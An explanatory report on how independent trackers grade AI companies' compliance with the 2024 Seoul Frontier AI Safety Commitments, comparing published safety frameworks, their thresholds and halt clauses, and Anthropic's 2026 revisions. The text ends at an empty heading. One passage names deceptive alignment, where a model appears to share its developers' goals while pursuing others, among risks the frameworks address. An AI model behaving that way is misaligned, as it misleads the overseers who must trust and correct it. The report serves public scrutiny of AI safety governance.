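# How independent trackers grade compliance with AI summit commitments, and what they found

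## What companies promised at Seoul and who checks it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. They cover severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit, the second in a series of international AI meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris meeting, a policy on how it measures these risks and what it will do if they grow too great. Four more companies signed in the days before the Paris meeting.

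Nonprofits, university researchers and one private individual have since tried to determine whether the companies kept their promises. These trackers use checklists, rubrics (written criteria with rules for scoring each one), panels of experts and comparisons between successive versions of a company's policy. Their ratings do not always agree, partly because the pledges are worded precisely in some places and very loosely in others.

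### The basic terms

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) classifies them as risk management policies that outline what companies *intend* to do. A framework is therefore mostly about future conduct, and readers can judge its text long before any event tests it.

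Most frameworks are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company says it must act. For instance, a company might write that once a model can give someone without scientific training real help towards a biological weapon, it will not release that model to the public until certain safeguards are in place. In a halt commitment, the company goes further and promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

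A model card, also called a system card, is a document that a company publishes with a particular model to report the tests it has already run and the model's limits. People who want to check whether a company follows its framework usually start by comparing the framework with the model card.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text, which opens with companies promising to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly. They also promise to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check because it specifies a document and a deadline. Someone still has to judge whether the document focuses on severe risks or is a general statement about responsible AI under a new title.

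Three outcomes follow, divided into eight numbered paragraphs. Five are under Outcome 1, which is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks.

Under paragraph I, companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, again "as appropriate", evaluations by independent third parties and by the government of the country where the company is headquartered. An outsider can see whether a company published an assessment before a release, but a company that used no external evaluators can say it did not find them appropriate.

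Paragraph II commits companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to reaching them. Companies should explain how they arrived at the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take advice from "trusted actors". A note at the end of the text lets them define a threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, but adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the closest the commitments come to a standard of measurement, and it gives a grader good reason to mark down a vague threshold. It does not specify whether only the company must be able to make the assessment, or also an outsider using only the published documents.

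In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will find and apply mitigations, or measures that lower the risk. The examples are changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whether a framework covers this is a matter of fact, but judging whether the measures would work takes experts, who may well disagree.

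The commitment to halt is in paragraph IV. Companies agree to set out explicit processes for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold, and to keep developing or deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot achieve this. The wording is about as direct as voluntary pledges get, and the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the promise among the three points at the top. However, each company sets its own threshold, chooses the mitigations and estimates the remaining risk.

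Paragraph V is softer. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the commitments above, to have processes for monitoring whether their mitigations are adequate, and to contribute to emerging best practice, international standards and the science of risk assessment. Only a company that invested nothing would clearly break the investment promise.

Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely. In its only paragraph, VI, they promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, to develop and keep reviewing internal governance, and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". Outsiders can check whether a company has named a responsible officer or committee, but they can rarely see the budget.

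Outcome 3 is appropriate transparency towards outsiders, including governments. Under paragraph VII, companies commit to being publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors. Each company decides for itself whether an exception applies, so a reader who finds a gap in a model card cannot tell whether the company had a good reason for it. Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A company could satisfy a literal reading of this paragraph by explaining that no outsider takes part.

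Three of the promises are specific: to publish by a set date, to define risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above those thresholds. A tracker can confirm publication with a web search and read the thresholds in the published document. But outsiders can check the promise not to deploy only if the thresholds are precise enough for them to tell whether a released model exceeded them. The promise not to develop is even harder to check, since a company may train and use a model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

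### Room to change, and what else the companies signed

A clause near the top of the text, relevant to every later dispute about weakened frameworks, says that the companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The companies promise to be transparent about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". The clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the commitment to halt is in paragraph IV. A company that dropped this commitment could therefore argue that it had only changed its approach, as long as it explained the change publicly. A critic could answer that the outcomes have not changed, and that a company without a stopping point no longer manages risk effectively. The text does not settle which reading is right, but it does add a duty that trackers can test, to explain changes publicly.

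Separately from the eight paragraphs, the companies affirm that they will implement a list of current best practices:

- red-teaming of their models, inside and outside the company, in which testers attack a model to find its faults;
- work towards sharing information;
- investment in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased weights;
- incentives for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
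- ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI;
- public reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- priority for research on the risks AI poses to society;
- use of frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges.

The items have no thresholds and no deadline of their own. The sixth matters most for checking compliance because it describes what a model card contains, though it doesn't use the term.

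The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose models have fallen behind the leaders might argue that the commitments don't currently apply to any of them. The text gives no procedure for deciding whether that is correct.

### Who signed

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, from China. Some build the world's most capable models, while others are better known for phones, search engines or business software.

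MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the sixteen original signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, which brought the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. Companies that signed that week had almost no time to write a framework before the deadline, so a count of who published on time depends on whether it covers the original sixteen or all twenty. By December 2025, METR had found that twelve of the twenty had published policies.

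### No appointed inspector

Neither the text of the commitments nor the press release assigns anyone to monitor compliance. The closest provision is paragraph VII, under which companies should share confidential details with their home governments "or appointed body, as appropriate", but it doesn't name a body. The official web page for the pledges, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an update log with two entries, one for first publication and one for the addition of later signatories, and neither records whether companies kept their commitments.

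Governments also made agreements at the summit, but none amounts to an audit of the sixteen companies' promises. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that research AI risks. The aim, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, was to align work on research, standards and testing. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that governments also agreed to prepare work on risk thresholds for discussion before the Paris summit.

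There was already some reason to check whether companies kept such promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access. Computer Weekly raised this with the responsible UK department for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

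Some experts quoted in the UK government's press release were more guarded. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the pledges to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a complaint that people paid almost no attention to the content of existing frameworks or whether companies followed them.

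### The trackers

Two organisations started from the Seoul pledge itself. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog that monitors technology companies, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in the days after the deadline and graded the original sixteen signatories on the pledge. METR compares the contents of the companies' policies without grading them. It also keeps an index, *Published company policies*, with dated versions of the documents and a warning that inclusion is not an endorsement. METR's founder also welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release, and METR offers help to companies that are writing such policies.

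SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades the frameworks as risk management. In July 2025 it scored them on 65 criteria, each from 0% (principle absent) to 100% (exemplary implementation), according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a longer study on the same subject, covers twelve companies.

The other three look at more than frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which is adherence to the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine companies signed the commitments, so the index leaves out thirteen of the twenty signatories. The institute (FLI) has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities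 grow* (2026). AI Lab Watch was the work of one man, Zach Stein-Perlman. His *Introducing AI Lab Watch* describes the project as unfunded and unaffiliated, a collection of information on what AI companies should do and what they are doing. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It measures disclosure in general, which is more relevant to paragraph VII of the commitments than to the rest. The latest edition is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

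The six trackers are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. It also draws on AI Lab Watch for its list of companies' safety research. Its reviewers do their own scoring, but where these trackers' ratings agree, the shared material may be part of the reason.

| Tracker | What it examines | Output | Latest edition |
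|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Whether the first sixteen signatories met each part of the Seoul pledge, and how well | Letter grade for each company | February 2025 |
| METR | The contents of published safety policies, and their successive versions | Comparative report and index, without grades | Report: December 2025; index: lists versions from 2026 |
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks as risk management | Percentage score for each company | July 2026 |
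| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Letter grades in six areas and overall | Summer 2026, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | What companies do, against a list of desirable actions | Percentage scores by action and company | September 2025; no longer maintained |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What 13 developers disclose, on 100 indicators | Transparency score for each company | December 2025 |

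## Checklists of who published a safety framework

The easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check is whether a company's safety framework exists. From 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, anyone could look for it on the company's website. The Midas Project graded the frameworks it found, while METR lists them without grading them. Their counts differ largely because they treat companies that published something, but not quite what they had promised, in different ways.

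### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, announced the tracker in a post on the forum LessWrong on the first official day of the summit. The tracker grades the original sixteen signatories but not the four companies that had joined three days earlier.

The Midas Project divided the pledge into components and counted a company as fully compliant only if it had publicly fulfilled every one, so a company with a thorough but unpublished policy would have failed. Ten of the sixteen companies fell short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the tracker's full breakdown: six companies had met the pledge, four had met it in part and six had not met it.

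Johnston also gave letter grades for quality, based on how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, on whether the company had put them into practice. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Even the six companies that fulfilled every component got no better than a B-.

The low marks seem to have been mainly due to the thresholds, which The Midas Project found vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about: misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

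The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague but still passed six companies, which is a little odd. The Seoul text requires that people be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a very vague threshold arguably fails that test. The Midas Project appears to have counted vague thresholds as thresholds and lowered the grades for vagueness. A stricter checker could have passed fewer than six companies, perhaps none.

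Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take". This caveat applies more to the grades than to the verdicts on whether a company had published a framework. Two careful readers would probably agree on whether Mistral AI had published one, but they could easily disagree on whether Anthropic deserved a B- or a B+. Johnston also invited corrections and said he planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies.

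Johnston concluded that compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Supporters of such policies had expected companies to compete to be the safest, or at least to try out different practices so that lawmakers could later adopt the best ones. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

ITU wrote that only six firms had "fully met the commitments", which is a stronger claim than The Midas Project's tracker supports. The Midas Project mainly reviewed published policies, along with evidence about conduct where there was any. The commitments also cover testing, security and release decisions, most of which nobody outside the companies could have verified in February 2025. It is safer to say that six companies had published a policy that The Midas Project accepted as complete.

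### Documents that keep part of the promise

Meta and Google both published frameworks around the deadline, and each contained a qualification that worried Johnston. Meta promised certain security measures "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston read this to mean that Meta would take the measures only if they were in its interest. Google described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

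Johnston asked whether policies with disclaimers like these count as fulfilling a commitment. He found nothing in the Seoul text that let a company abandon its promises because others were doing worse or because keeping them was bad for business. In the companies' partial defence, much of the Seoul text is hedged with "as appropriate". Google's reason for its condition was that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. Even Johnston thought it was good for Meta to state its intentions publicly, since this might help turn them into binding standards later. But the halt commitment in paragraph IV has no exception for what competitors do, so a company whose framework makes the whole protocol conditional on competitors' behaviour is promising less than it signed up to.

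The missing parts are easier to identify in other cases, such as Cohere's. Its February 2025 framework describes its practices under four headings: identifying risks, assessing and mitigating them, testing whether the mitigations work, and transparency (Cohere, 2025). METR later compared this document with eleven others and recorded which of nine common elements each one contained. Readers can use these findings, which are separate from The Midas Project's scoring, to check how much of the Seoul pledge Cohere's document covers.

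Cohere published a framework in the month of the deadline, but it is doubtful that the framework is "focused on severe risks". METR lists the threats the framework covers as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and notes that Cohere emphasises risks specific to particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones. The list does not include biological weapons, the standard example of a severe risk from AI.

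Paragraph I is about assessing risks. Cohere's framework has sections on evaluations and benchmarks, searches for vulnerabilities by its own staff and third parties, and testing by customers. METR does not count Cohere among the nine companies that specify when or how often they will run evaluations, so readers can't be sure that Cohere will evaluate every new model before release. Paragraph II is about thresholds, and METR found none. Cohere does well on paragraph III, which is about mitigations, because METR found measures to secure the model's weights and to limit misuse after release. On paragraph IV, METR found no conditions under which Cohere would halt deployment or development. It did find some form of accountability, which belongs to paragraph VI, and a process for updating the policy.

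Cohere's framework describes how the company reduces risk but doesn't name a level of risk at which it would stop. Cohere would therefore get full credit on a checklist that only counts documents, but partial credit at most on one that checks them against paragraphs II and IV.

METR found all nine elements in Meta's framework, but The Midas Project put Meta among the ten companies that had not fulfilled every component. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy addressed a subject, such as halting development, while The Midas Project judged whether the company had delivered what it promised at Seoul.

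### METR's index and the borderline cases

METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the policies that companies have published. Each entry gives the company's name, the policy's title, its publication date and, for some companies, the date of the latest update. A second list names the organisations that agreed to the Seoul commitments but have not yet published a framework. METR says it hopes that easy access will lead to more discussion, comparison and criticism.

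By December 2025 the index covered all twenty signatories, as follows.

| Status in METR's index, December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework listed | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| No framework yet | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
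| Mentioned separately | IBM, Samsung | – |

Even an ungraded list requires judgement, as the last row shows. IBM published a blog post about what it calls its AI safety and governance framework, but METR did not accept it. In METR's description, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks, which is what the pledge asks for. IBM still scores highly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness more generally.

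METR describes Samsung's AI Safety Framework as "on-device", meaning that it covers AI that runs on a phone or appliance rather than in a data centre. Such models are usually much smaller than the frontier models that the Seoul commitments cover. Samsung could reply that its framework covers the AI it actually makes, but then the pledge it signed may have barely applied to it. METR mentions the framework in a separate sentence and leaves Samsung off both lists.

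The count of twelve companies out of twenty includes Cohere but excludes IBM and Samsung, which is debatable. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia both emphasise domain-specific risks, and it found no capability thresholds in either company's policy or in Naver's. Counting only frameworks with thresholds would reduce the total to nine.

xAI's case turned on the status of the document. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a time when OpenAI's policy was still a beta version, lists xAI's Risk Management Framework with the word "Draft" after it. METR included it among the published policies all the same. The draft to which METR linked in its comparison of March 2025 has the date 20 February 2025 in its file name, ten days after the deadline and a day after The Midas Project announced its results. A date in a file name doesn't rule out an earlier version, so this is weak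 evidence that xAI was late. The label matters more. A company that publishes a draft has shown what it is considering, but it can still say that it has not committed itself to any of it. By December 2025 METR had removed the label and added a date for the latest update, and nothing in the index any longer indicated that xAI had first offered a draft.

Nvidia was also late. It signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, and the earlier copy of the index lists it among the companies without a framework, at a time when xAI's draft was already included. METR's March 2025 comparison links to Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment, so Nvidia seems to have published within about seven weeks of signing. It would have failed a check on 10 February but passed one in December. Whether seven weeks is a serious delay after three days' notice is debatable, but it is a different kind of failure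 from that of Mistral AI, which signed nine months before the deadline and still had no framework in December.

### Six, ten and twelve

The results from these two trackers are easy to confuse because both include the figure "ten of sixteen". The Midas Project found that ten of the first sixteen companies fell short of full compliance, while METR's index lists ten of the first sixteen as having published a framework. Both groups of ten include Meta and xAI, which published frameworks that did not satisfy The Midas Project.

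Six companies fulfilled the pledge, six did not fulfil it even in part, and six got an F. Six of the first sixteen signatories also have no framework in METR's index, if IBM and Samsung are counted among them. The last three groups are probably mostly the same companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. If they are exactly the same, Meta and xAI must be two of the four companies that complied in part. But The Midas Project's announcement named only three of the ten companies that fell short, and the group may have judged IBM or Samsung more leniently than METR did, or xAI's draft more harshly.

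Most of the apparent rise in compliance between February and December 2025, from 38% (six of sixteen) to 60% (twelve of twenty), comes from the change of standard. All ten of the original signatories that METR lists in December were already in the earlier copy of its index, so 63% of the original sixteen already complied by METR's standard. Two of the four companies that joined in February published a framework, which brings the share down slightly, to 60%.

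The number of published frameworks had grown before that. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. Naver followed in 2024 and Amazon and G42 in 2025, according to the dates in the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Cohere's framework dates from February 2025. The March 2025 comparison links to policies from xAI and Nvidia; the earlier index had listed xAI's as a draft and Nvidia's as missing. All twelve companies therefore seem to have published by the end of that month, and no others seem to have done so for the rest of the year. The deadline may well have hurried several companies along, but it had little effect on those that missed it, at least in the following nine months.

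*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports the same result by counting failures, and finds that eight of twenty signatories did not honour their commitment, including all three Chinese ones. Counting IBM and Samsung among the eight treats them as having published nothing that qualifies, which is harsher than METR's separate mention of them. The paper rightly adds that the problem is not specific to China, since five of the eight companies are from elsewhere. Still, all three Chinese signatories had failed to publish, compared with five of the seventeen others. That gap is wide, but three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance also issued its own safety commitments in 2024, which a count of Seoul frameworks leaves out. METR's index at one time linked to an article from the Carnegie Endowment,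 a think tank, on how closely those commitments resemble the Seoul ones.

By the summer of 2026, most new publishing was by companies that already had a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. All five were already among the twelve companies METR had counted. Their new versions may be better, but they don't increase the number of signatories that have kept the promise to publish.

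### How much a published document proves

A publication check is most reliable when it finds that a company has published no framework. Companies promised to publish by a set date, so one that had published nothing by then had broken its promise, unless it could show that it made no frontier AI and the pledge did not apply. A searcher might overlook a framework that exists only in Korean or Chinese, but the company would have every reason to send the tracker a link. This is also the only method of grading the Seoul commitments that anyone who doubts the result can repeat in an afternoon.

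A published framework proves much less than a missing one. It shows that the company was willing to put something in writing, which is useful because critics can quote it and staff can appeal to it. It doesn't show whether the policy is good, whether the company had to change anything to comply, or whether anyone there consults the policy before a release. Judging the policy's quality takes a close reading of its clauses. A checklist can also miss safety work that a company does without a published framework. Mistral AI, for example, may test its models for dangerous abilities without having published one.

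A count of frameworks also doesn't show whether a company has removed its strongest promises, because the company stays on the list as long as some version of its policy remains online. By June 2026, METR's index had reached version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which counts the same as the first version.

A new entry on these checklists also means something different now. In February 2025, the Seoul pledge was a likely reason for a company to publish a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53, parts of which METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework on their websites and comply with it. A framework published today by a large company that sells AI in California may therefore only show that the company obeys the law.

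## Whether the frameworks set measurable thresholds and a duty to halt

Showing that a company has broken a promise in its framework is much harder than showing that it never published a framework, because the company chose the wording. The company can say that its model never reached a vague threshold, and it can continue without breaking its promise if the framework says that it "may" halt instead of that it "will".

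Close reading of such clauses can show that a company has left itself free to proceed, but not how it will use that freedom. The clauses are also easy to misread, because one that looks firm may be weakened by the definition of a key term a few pages away. And companies revise these documents so often that an accurate quotation may be out of date within months.

### Tests for thresholds and halt clauses

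A checkable threshold has four parts: something to measure, a level, a test of whether a model has reached that level, and a response the company must make if it has. For example, a hypothetical company might have an outside group run a trial in which biology undergraduates use its model to work through a laboratory protocol. If they complete at least half the steps, the company must withhold the model from the public until its filters block 99% of requests for help with such protocols. The trial would show whether the model had reached the level, even if people disagreed about whether half was the right one.

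SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calls for a similar structure, in which each level of risk requires a set level of safeguards. The company should commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards fall short. Both levels should be based on a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk the company says it will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm.

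The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is sensible, because a threshold the model has already crossed can no longer serve as a warning.

A credible halt commitment needs a trigger, usually a measurable threshold, and a duty to stop when it is reached, not just to consider stopping. It should name the person or body that decides. It should also have no escape clause, meaning a condition that releases the company from the duty just when keeping it becomes expensive. No voluntary policy fully meets this last requirement, because a company can always amend the policy, but an escape clause lets the company proceed without an amendment.

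### How precise the thresholds are

The table below applies both tests to five frameworks. The Anthropic entries come from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the OpenAI entries come from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The quotations for the other three companies come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025, and later versions may be worded differently.

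| Framework | Example of a threshold | Missing from the wording | Halt clause | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress at "double the rate" because of automated research | A fixed test | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Applies only in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | A level for "meaningful", and a fixed test | "We do not deploy models" at the High level until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders decide what is sufficient |
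| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Help with weapons that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | A level for "severe", and a fixed test | METR lists conditions for halting both deployment and development | No clear decision-maker, according to a Future of Life Institute reviewer |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | A fixed test | "We will stop development" | Applies only if Meta finds that it can't mitigate the risk |
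| xAI, as of December 2025 | "Quantitative thresholds" that xAI "may utilize" | A required response | METR lists conditions for halting deployment, but not development | No defined decision-maker, according to a Future of Life Institute reviewer |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most precise of its four, and it shows how hard it is to define a threshold precisely. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

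This threshold gives a measure and a level, but Anthropic does not name an index of AI progress or a test, and it decides for itself whether the threshold has been met. It has also redefined the threshold twice since February 2026. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing down. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

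OpenAI and Meta both assess what a model adds to what people could already do, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed whatever competitors release. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model could arguably drop below the threshold once another company had released something similar. Microsoft, which is not in the table, uses levels that depend on who gets help and with what. At its High level for weapons, for example, a model gives meaningful help with a novel threat to an expert, or with a known threat to someone with a general scientific education. "Meaningful" is still open to dispute, but the levels do specify the user and the kind of threat. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible.

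METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so xAI should do well on measurable thresholds. Its commitment to act on them is weaker. xAI describes the thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release. An outsider might therefore be able to prove that an xAI model had crossed a threshold but not that xAI had broken a commitment.

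OpenAI's framework has a High level, for capabilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical level, for those that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, found that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards and had not described its capability tests in detail.

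This became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study has a well-defined risk tolerance. The study scored all of them below 25% on risk tolerance, partly because they use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This weakens even the better thresholds. OpenAI's rule that risks must be "sufficiently minimized", for example, is indefinite because OpenAI hasn't stated how likely a disaster it would accept. The company instead sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses safeguards,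 so outsiders can't check the result against a stated limit or easily tell whether the tolerance rises from one model to the next.

### Who promises to halt

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what would trigger a halt at either company.

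By METR's account, six of the twenty signatories had a framework in December 2025 that addressed all of paragraph IV. That is probably the highest the count has been, because METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

Even frameworks that mention halting often word it so loosely that a company could comply without pausing. According to SaferAI's study, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

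The study also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards everywhere. Suppose two companies each promise to be no more dangerous than the other. One weakens its safeguards slightly by mistake, the other feels free to match it, and the first can then treat the new level as normal. Both companies' models are now more dangerous, although only the initial mistake broke a promise.

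### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary, Williams and Freund also interpret the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic now writes that it had committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

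Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, began separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and version 3.4 still does. Under the recommendations, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations anyway, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

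What remains of the duty to halt is in an appendix about competitors. It covers two situations in which Anthropic "will delay" development and deployment:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then be able to argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must wait until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
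- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safety measures, as far as it can judge them, before it proceeds.

In a third situation, where a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

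These clauses are weaker than they look because "highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate research, would not trigger either duty to delay. Anthropic promises to apply strong safeguards to such a model whatever competitors do, but it doesn't promise to hold the model back if the safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

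The clauses also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither duty would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would have strong safety measures. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite. It says the situation has not arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy does well at specifying who decides. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions about risk and release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must also approve.

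Anthropic has not restored the old pledge in any of the four later versions. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has this freedom, and Anthropic noted that it had always had it. In the current text Anthropic goes a little further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations in the appendix, which is the sort of wording SaferAI criticised at other companies. Versions 3.2 to 3.4 mainly changed thresholds and reporting, and gave the trust more say over outside reviews.

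### Whether four companies have retreated

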